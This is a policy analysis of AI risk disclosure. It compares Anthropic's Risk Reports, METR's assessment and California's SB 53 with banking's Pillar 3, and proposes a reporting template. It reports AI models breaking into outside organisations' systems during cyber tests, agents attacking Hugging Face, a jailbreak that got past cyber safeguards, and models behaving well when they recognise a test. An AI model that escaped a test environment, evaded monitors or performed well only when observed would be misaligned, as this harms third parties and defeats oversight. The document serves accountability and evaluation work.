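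### The ratings and the test incidents

On 30 July, two weeks before the August report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to stay within a practice environment, but mistakes in the setup let the models reach the internet. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

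These incidents don't show that any published rating was wrong. The ratings concern catastrophes, and the incidents were serious but far from catastrophic. The February report also focused on Opus 4.6, which wasn't among the models Anthropic named in July.

Evidence of this kind could rarely show that a rating was wrong. Suppose "very low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and "low" means 1%. Even at 1%, 99 years out of 100 would pass without a catastrophe, and it would take about 300 such years to cast serious doubt on the 1% figure. Banks have the same problem with their safest borrowers, but a bank at least has several hundred of them to count.

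The incidents are much more informative about the arguments behind the ratings. Anthropic's case for low misalignment risk depends on its tests finding bad behaviour before a model goes into wide use. After investigating the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not alerted it to misalignment this severe. One of the methods supporting the ratings had missed what it was supposed to find, so this was not just bad luck with a sound method of assessing risk.

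Anthropic's investigation could not identify a single cause, but it found that the biased reasoning had become less common in successive production models. Anthropic thinks changes to training explain the improvement and offers some evidence. It has added tests for the same behaviour, including an exercise deliberately misconfigured so that the model can't solve it within the rules. These tests should catch a repeat, but they give less assurance about misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet.

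Anthropic raised its published rating from "very low" to "low" partly in response to these incidents. But it published the August report before it had finished examining them, and it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of one incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic had also become less confident that severe misalignment would be easy to notice, because agents belonging to OpenAI, another frontier developer, had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

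Thezvi finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the Risk Report's main threats, although he understands the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough by themselves. The most informative evidence about misalignment in 2026 came from cybersecurity tests, so a reader who wanted to know what had gone wrong would have had to look elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reports that the company extended its monitoring to most internal work by its most capable agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Because the incidents happened in other organisations' test environments, Anthropic also asked every outside tester that uses models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. These are real changes in conduct, but the incidents prompted them,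 and there is no sign that anyone outside the company demanded them after reading a Risk Report.

### METR writes its own assessment

In each of these reviews, METR began with an argument Anthropic had already made. That gives the developer a good deal of influence, because it chooses the threats, the evidence and the order in which a reviewer sees them. METR made the assessment itself for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot exercise.

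METR assessed the risk of rogue deployment, in which AI agents inside a developer operate outside its control. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies also showed METR unpublished evidence about how they keep their agents under control. METR organised its six main findings by whether the agents had the means to cause harm, a motive to try and an opportunity to succeed.

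METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work, more than 20 times as many people as answered Anthropic's survey. METR's doubts about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work also apply to its own survey, but METR had much more evidence than the survey alone.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) cites the Frontier Risk Report for the view that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the systems that monitor them. This bears directly on the August equation because it independently supports Anthropic's claim that safeguards would probably stop most harm. But it applies to the models in use in February and March, and Mythos 5 and Model 2 came later.

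The terms of publication were better than for the reviews. Each company received a private report about its own models and could decide which of its confidential evidence METR made public, but none had editorial control. METR also states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies didn't redact anything important to its conclusions, which is very useful to readers who can't see the evidence. METR made that judgment itself, whereas under Anthropic's policy the company's officers, its board or the Trust decide whether a redaction matters.

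Having one assessor for four developers should also make comparison easier. A "low" rating from Anthropic might not mean the same thing as one from OpenAI, just as two banks' probability-of-default estimates may not be comparable. METR could apply the same standard to all four developers. The private reports limit this advantage, because the public report doesn't include everything METR concluded about each company.

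METR still has much less power than a bank supervisor. It can't require developers to take part, and one that disliked the result could refuse next time. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was not among the four that took part. METR can only publish its findings, whereas a supervisor can also order a bank to hold more capital.

Timing and scope also limited METR's assessment. It covered 16 February to 16 March and appeared about two months later, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. It dealt with agents working inside the four companies. It did not cover the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, which began in April in test environments run by someone else.

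## What the law makes AI developers publish

Anthropic chose to publish its Risk Reports, and developers don't have to let METR assess them, but banks must make Pillar 3 disclosures. The closest equivalent to Pillar 3 for AI developers is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then asked a group of experts how the state should regulate the most capable models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that in practice the state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public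 bodies check their claims.

### What developers must publish

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

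Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this concerns risk, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could release one of the world's most capable models and meet the requirement with a page of product information.

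A large developer must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. It can put all of this in a system card.

The developer must also publish the framework, which describes how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The law doesn't set a standard for any of them, but the developer must follow whatever framework it publishes, review it every year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

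SB 53 defines the catastrophic risk that developers have to assess as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

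The Basel rules also define default for every bank, but banks then have to estimate the probability of default. SB 53 doesn't require a number, so a developer's summary can be as vague as Anthropic's ratings.

Developers also have some control over when they must report, because each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, complained that Google had just released a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think without discussing its safety at all. Whether that broke the law would depend partly on whether the new version was "substantially modified" under the test in Google's own framework.

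A developer must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but not what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a programming model, went further. It reported that the UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a prompt that got past the model's cyber safeguards. The prompt succeeded on 78% of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. Under the requirement, OpenAI could have said only that the institute had tested the safeguards, unless a court found the omission misleading.

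### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full text for five years.

These rules have the same gap as Anthropic's policy. The gap matters more here because the law requires only summaries, which already leave out most of the evidence.

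SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it targets dishonesty and carelessness rather than sincere optimism. A false claim that a filter was running would be much easier to prosecute than an optimistic rating of "very low", because a rating is hard to prove false when nobody has defined the term.

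The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties can't sue over a developer's failure to comply.

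A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Metro Bank, a far smaller company, incurred fines of about £15 million. Thezvi thinks that avoiding even several million dollars in fines wouldn't be worth delaying a model by a day. Metro also had to worry about how its shareholders would react. If investors don't punish an AI developer, it risks little under SB 53 except embarrassment.

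### What only the state sees

The public reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer sends summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries. Anthropic told the public about its unreleased Model 2, but SB 53 didn't require it to.

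Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. These reports are confidential too. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymous, aggregated account of them each year. As with the Basel Committee's unlabelled charts of 2013, readers may learn that something went wrong but not at which company.

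The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a model breaking into another company's systems counts only if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July may not have met this definition.

### How the bill lost its audits

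An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to bank regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), it would have required independent audits from 2030, made developers publish their assessments of internal use, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. It would also have counted a developer as large once its revenue passed $100 million. Legislators dropped all four provisions to satisfy the bill's opponents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

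Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, predicted in February that audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also thought it was too soon to judge whether the law was working.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have made different choices about who should check a developer's claims. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers the period up to June 2026, finds broad agreement that developers should assess and reduce severe risks and publish a safety framework, but no such agreement on outside evaluation.

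New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is the law most like SB 53. Its first version required outside evaluation, but legislators dropped that requirement after fierce opposition, and the final version only makes developers disclose whether they used any. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but does not protect whistleblowers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

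Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California and New York dropped. How much the audits reveal will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine, since an auditor who only confirms that a framework covers every required subject will learn little.

The European Union relies more on its regulator. Developers can sign its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs sends its full report on a model to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees much less. This is closer to the private returns that banks file with supervisors than to Pillar 3. A regulator with the full report can challenge it, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. According to CSIS, the EU rules also cover more models and a wider range of harms than any state law.

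As of December 2026, SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, New York's law is about to take effect, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. A federal law could still override all three states' laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state AI laws. In June, the White House set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their models.

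### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests. OpenAI could therefore no longer rule out that the model could carry out serious attacks, though the results didn't prove that it could.

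By 10 February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, SB 53, by failing to follow its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI hadn't put required safeguards in place before release. The framework required these safeguards for models rated High in cybersecurity, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do.

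OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said neither its tests nor its internal experts had found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had already given this reading in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the next version clearer.

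Readers can settle some of the dispute from published documents, without a leak or an inspection. OpenAI had treated the model as High. It also conceded in the system card that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for the formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

Anyone could also read the framework and judge what it required. Thezvi found nothing ambiguous in it, and neither did Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored SB 53. Both are critics of OpenAI, so their agreement isn't decisive, and OpenAI may well have meant what it says it meant. But a public commitment offers little assurance if the company that made it can later say it was narrower than it looked.

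Outsiders couldn't establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI couldn't be very sure either. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability and had relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. According to thezvi, the model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, readers can't tell whether that score is reassuring. The Midas Project argued that the predecessor had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

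OpenAI assumed the model was dangerous in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but it did not make the same assumption about autonomy. Thezvi argues that it should have. This criticism holds even if OpenAI read the framework correctly, but it would prove a violation only if the framework required equal caution about both.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action seems to have become public since. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same safeguard.

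The good-faith exemption covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI might have broken the law even if it sincerely misread its own framework. A court would also have had to decide whether OpenAI's explanation in the system card materially changed the framework or only clarified it. If it was a material change, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the new version and justify it. Otherwise, it didn't have to do anything more.

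The dispute shows that outsiders can quickly enforce a specific promise, at least in public debate. They took five days, while investors took months to learn about JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model. But they could do so only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific commitment and then admitted what it lacked. Thezvi points out that SB 53 therefore penalises a developer for good commitments and for honesty. A company with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card would have given the Midas Project nothing to compare.

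### SB 53 beside the Pillar 3 templates

| What banks must provide under Pillar 3 | Nearest requirement in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| A description of how their models work | The framework, in whatever form the developer chooses |
| Estimates of default and loss for each risk band (CR6) | A summary of results, with no figures required |
| Reasons for changes in risk-weighted assets (CR8) | A justification for changes to the framework, but not for changes in results |
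| Predicted defaults beside actual defaults (CR9) | None |
| The bank's own figure beside the standardised one (CMS1 and CMS2) | None |
| A senior officer's written statement about the controls behind the report | None, though false statements are illegal |

The most serious gap is probably the lack of anything like CR9. A developer never has to report whether the tests in an earlier assessment missed something or whether its safeguards worked as expected. It could release five models with confident summaries, be wrong about three of them, and leave readers to find the errors themselves.

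CMS1 and CMS2 would be harder to copy because AI developers have no equivalent of the standardised approach to fill the second column.

California's legislators seem to have wanted something closer to the templates. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the Assembly committee noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and they vary as a result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and thezvi counted 212 pages in Anthropic's system card and 33 in OpenAI's. Length is a poor measure of quality, but a reader comparing the two models' risks has to work out which parts of the two documents correspond, as readers of bank reports did before the templates.

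SB 53 improves on Pillar 3 in some ways. Developers must publish their reports by the time they release a model, whereas a bank's figures can be months old. The law also protects employees responsible for safety if they report violations or serious dangers to the Attorney General. For example, an employee might have been able to report the gap in Anthropic's filters.

### Whether transparency is enough

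The main objection to SB 53 is that nobody has to check what developers publish. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way of verifying compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

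The usual argument for requiring only disclosure is that lawmakers don't yet know enough to do more. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives later lawmakers evidence. Brookings describes the thinking behind SB 53 in similar terms, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

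The limitations of current tests are a good argument against writing fixed safety thresholds into law. OpenAI listed serious limitations in each of the three cyber tests it used for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its simulated networks, for example, lacked the defenders and monitoring that a real attacker would face. If a law had set a pass mark on those tests in 2025, it would have given official status to measures that OpenAI itself considered incomplete.

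But disclosure builds evidence only if somebody can use what developers disclose. The public gets summaries in no common format, which will be hard to compare across companies or over time. The state gets the more revealing material on internal use and incidents, but researchers can't see it, and the internal-use reports are also only summaries. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no routine power to inspect the evidence behind them. So the law supplies a good deal of trust and not much verification. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend it as a first step, but they also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that it hears about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.)

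Uncertainty about AI is also a much weaker reason to leave out audits than to leave out thresholds. An auditor doesn't need an agreed measure of catastrophic risk to check whether a developer ran the tests it described, reported the results correctly and kept its safeguards on. A developer doesn't need one either to compare its last assessment with what happened next. Uncertainty doesn't explain why SB 53 requires neither audits nor these comparisons, and the history of the bill suggests that industry opposition does.

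By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California for a stricter law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach other organisations' security, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models couldn't get around internal controls. These rules would require developers to act as well as publish. They would also make competitors do work that OpenAI was already doing, since it had described its own security improvements as substantial engineering work (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to ask, but the Hugging Face attack had also shown that the problem was real.

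Illinois's audits should eventually provide some evidence about what checking adds. Their effect will be hard to measure because the three states' laws largely apply to the same few companies, which leaves no unaudited group for comparison. The most informative result would be an auditor finding that a developer's earlier public report was wrong.

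## What a published AI risk assessment would have to contain

California makes large developers summarise their risk assessments, but the developers decide what goes into the summaries. Banks had much the same freedom until the Basel Committee introduced templates in 2015, and a template for AI developers could borrow much from those. Much of the work has already been done for tests of what a model can do.

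### A checklist for dangerous-capability tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model knows enough chemistry or biology to help someone make a weapon. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, how its makers built and marked it, how the testers prompted the model, how the model scored, how people score on the test, and what the developer concluded. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

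The criteria on the developer's reasoning are the most demanding. A developer should state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one of the standard's sample answers, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, rules out expert skill at fixing laboratory problems, and a higher score leads to more testing. The developer should also report what evidence would have changed its conclusion and how it expects performance to change over the next three to six months. Finally, it should report how long staff had to consider the results before release and whether any staff disagreed.

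STREAM grades only how well developers report their tests. A developer could run a useless test, describe it fully and get full marks, although readers could then see that the test was useless.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-reported test, and Google met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one developer or another, so each developer could have improved a lot by copying the others. None of them gave an example question, fully described how it had prompted the model, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

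Some of the omissions affected what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creator, SecureBio, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI published before SecureBio recommended that version, so it wasn't hiding anything, but its readers would have thought the newer model was no better.

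Google compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison slightly favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

The scoring involved judgement, all three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the reports they graded were published before the standard existed. But two of the researchers scored most of the tests independently, and they let the companies object before settling the results. They had chosen three of the more detailed reports of the time, so the average report was probably worse. They had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed, so the scores may understate what developers publish now.

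### Eight entries

STREAM covers one test at a time, but a risk assessment must also use the tests to reach a conclusion about everything the developer runs. Proposals on risk modeling and auditing help with this. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reviews ways to estimate probabilities from little data, mostly by asking experts and revising their answers as test results come in. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws on similar tools from older fields of engineering. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers who should check a developer's claims, what access they should have, and how much assurance different audits can give.

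A format that combined these with Pillar 3 could have eight entries.

| Entry | Banking feature it adapts | Optimism it would expose | Closest AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered, including internal ones, and those left out | Risk-weighted assets, which include every exposure | Omitting the most dangerous model | STREAM, for the version tested |
| Risk level on a defined scale, with a range | Probability-of-default bands | A "very low" that could mean anything | Risk modelling |
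| Every estimate or judgement behind the conclusion, with sample size and source | Inputs to the risk-weight formula (CR6) | A confident conclusion from thin evidence | STREAM and risk modelling |
| Earlier predictions beside later incidents and near misses | Predicted and actual defaults (CR9) | Methods that keep missing problems | STREAM, for near-term predictions |
| Changes since the last report, by cause | Reasons for changes in risk-weighted assets (CR8) | A rating that improves because the method changed | Anthropic's own lists of changes |
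| Results on a common test protocol beside the developer's own | Modelled and standardised figures (CMS1 and CMS2) | Choosing a flattering test | METR's assessment of four developers |
| Share of use that each safeguard covers | The split between secured and unsecured lending | Safeguards that aren't running everywhere | Audit proposals |
| Sign-off, outside review and the importance of each redaction | A senior officer's attestation | Conclusions that depend on hidden evidence | STREAM and audit proposals |

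### Models and ratings

A bank can't easily leave a loan out of its risk-weighted assets, because its exposures have to match a balance sheet that auditors check. A list of AI models has no audited total to match, and developers run many variants. In February, for example, Anthropic gave only brief assessments of a version of Opus 4.6 trained to refuse fewer requests and a version of Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work. The entry therefore needs a line for the models the developer left out and why, as well as a coverage date. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's August report, notes that the report's coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. According to thezvi, a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

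A developer could state the risk level by choosing from bands of annual probability, such as below 0.01%, 0.01% to 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. It would also give a best estimate and a range, and define the harm, because definitions differ. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, which is much worse than the 50 casualties in California's law. Anthropic also assesses the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does, and the entry should distinguish between the two.

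Banks can compare the defaults they predicted for each probability band with the defaults that occurred, but nobody can check an estimated probability of an AI catastrophe this way. A developer's estimate would therefore be an opinion, and critics could fairly call it falsely precise. It would still be more informative than "very low", which is also an opinion. A range such as 0.01% to 2% would at least show readers how uncertain the developer is.

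### The evidence behind the rating

Each row of the evidence table would give a claim, the estimate or judgement behind it, the sample size, the source, and the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers often leave out that last item. METR noted in its review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how often a model could misbehave before Anthropic would treat it as evidence of dangerous goals.

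The table should also list assumptions. METR wanted Anthropic to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards, since the argument about sabotage at other companies depended on it. The table should include smaller gaps too. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, but the scan had failed on 4% of them, which METR learned only in private. Staff checked the missing 4% by hand and METR was largely satisfied, so publishing the figure would have done Anthropic little harm.

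The comparison with banks is weakest here, because AI has no equivalent of the Basel formula to turn 20 lines of evidence into a rating. Risk modellers can partly address this with Bayesian networks, which set out how the probability of each event depends on the others. Such a network could show how one false claim in Anthropic's August argument would make several factors too low at once. Experts would still supply most of the probabilities, though, so the network would only make their disagreements easier to find.

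### Predictions, incidents and corrections

Catastrophes are too rare to test a risk rating against, so developers would have to predict smaller events. A developer could forecast whether outside testers will get past its filters within ten hours, or whether an agent will reach the internet from a closed test before the next report. METR complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

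Suppose a developer gives each of 20 such events a 10% chance, so that it should expect two, and six happen. If the events were independent, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so the developer was probably too optimistic. Because one weakness could cause several incidents, as a recession causes many defaults, this evidence is weaker than it would be for independent events, but it could be available within six months.

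A bank also learns of a default without having to look for it, because the borrower stops paying. A near miss may go unrecorded unless the developer monitors its models, so a careful developer could report more near misses than a careless one. Each count therefore needs to be published with the share of activity the developer monitored.

The entry on changes would sort them into new models, new methods, new safeguards and corrections. In August, Anthropic raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low" because it had overlooked the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web. A reader who saw only the two published ratings would think the risk had grown since February, when in fact Anthropic had underestimated it.

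Changes of method cause similar confusion. Anthropic also changed its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons between the two reports. A developer that changes a threshold should report its result under both the old and new ones, just as companies restate last year's accounts when accounting rules change. Anthropic has done some of this. Its system card for Mythos Preview gives updated scores for earlier models and explains how the new model affects the previous Risk Report's analysis. But a change in a verbal rating can't be split into amounts that add up to a total, as a change in risk-weighted assets can, so a developer could only name the causes and say which mattered most.

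### A common test

Under a common protocol, an outside body would choose the tests, prompts, computing budget and scoring method, and each developer would publish the result beside its own. The two versions of the virology test show how much those choices matter. The developer would have to explain any large gap between the two results, though a gap would not prove it wrong, because it may know better how to get the most out of its own model.

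Standardised risk weights are crude but last for years, while AI tests stop being useful sooner because models reach the maximum score or learn the answers in training. The outside body would therefore have to keep most questions private and replace its tests often. It could run the old and new tests side by side for one round so that readers could still compare results over time.

### Filters and gaps

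An entry on coverage might have shown that Anthropic's biological filters weren't running on contractors' conversations, because filling it in would have required comparing the number of conversations with the number the filters had checked. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of alerts, so conversations that should have raised an alarm didn't appear in the logs.

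The share of conversations a filter covers is a poor guide to the share of risk it covers, because attackers look for the gap. Suppose a filter covers 99% of use and stops 95% of the dangerous requests it sees. If attackers' requests are spread evenly across all use, about 6% get through. If half of those requests are sent through the uncovered 1%, more than half get through. A bank's unsecured loans don't attract defaulters in this way. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors' suppliers, so the gap was reachable.

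### What a clean result proves

Developers often support a low rating by reporting that a model never did something harmful in testing. Suppose a model has 300 chances to disable a monitor and never takes one. If it would do so with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% this is about 5%, so even a model that misbehaves once in every hundred trials would occasionally pass. For n trials, the highest rate that a clean result fails to rule out at 95% confidence comes from:

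(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 trials the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

The risk implied by a 1% rate depends on how often agents have the opportunity to disable a monitor. If a developer's agents have 10,000 opportunities a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 disabled monitors a day. To bound the rate at one a day, the developer would need about 30,000 trials in which no monitor was disabled.

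The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 variations on each of ten scenarios, and the model behaves the same way in every variation of a scenario, the developer effectively has only ten trials and the bound is about 26%.

The result is weaker still if the model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 trials show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the bound for real situations is about 10%. If it recognises every trial, there is no bound. The developer may not know how many trials the model recognised, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

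METR expected models to notice that the scenarios in the sabotage report were artificial, even though Anthropic had argued that it generated fresh ones for each run. METR wanted a much deeper analysis of how noticing this affected the models' behaviour. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and listed this as a limitation of its argument. The evidence table should therefore give the number of trials, the number of distinct scenarios, and an estimate of how many scenarios the model recognised as tests.

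Developers usually have other evidence too, and Bayesian methods let them combine it with a test. Suppose experts put the chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency at 10%, and a test would catch the tendency 80% of the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 2.2%:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

If the model recognises most of the test as a test, so that the test would catch the tendency only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has the tendency only from 10% to 8.2%. A developer that published the 10% starting estimate, the 80% detection rate and the resulting 2.2% would let readers substitute their own figures.

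Anthropic's check of the unfiltered contractor conversations shows how much a review can rely on sampling. According to Clubic, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, scanned all 133 million exchanges and flagged 1,197. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the 378. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

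Even if the 30 were a random sample and none were bad, up to about 35 of the 378 conversations could still be bad. That matters little, since Anthropic had identified the 378 as tests. The larger uncertainty is how many dangerous exchanges Sonnet 5 missed. Reading 3,000 unflagged exchanges and finding none that were dangerous would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of dangerous exchanges, which could still mean 133,000 of them. It would be more useful to publish how often the scanner misses conversations already known to be dangerous.

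### The automated-research claim, entry by entry

In February, Anthropic claimed that automated research posed a "very low" risk. The section making that claim is a good test of the format because it is short and METR has since examined it closely. The table shows what it contained.

| Entry | What Anthropic published | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Opus 4.6, as the most capable; the others are weaker | Models still in training |
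| Risk level | "Very low", for Anthropic alone and for an industry that behaved like it | Any definition, number or range |
| Evidence | Three sets of tests, a survey of 16 staff, and a trend in which Anthropic had low confidence | The number of tasks in the internal tests, the uncertainty in the scores, the survey's answer options |
| Predictions | None to check, as this was the first report on the subject | Predictions for the next report to check |
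| Changes | None, for the same reason | Not applicable yet |
| Common protocol | A public software test, on a subset of 45 problems | Results from a test that an outsider set and ran |
| Safeguards | Monitoring of research ability and checks for dangerous goals | The share of use that staff monitor |
| Sign-off and review | Nothing in the section | A named officer, an outside reviewer, and a list of evidence held back |

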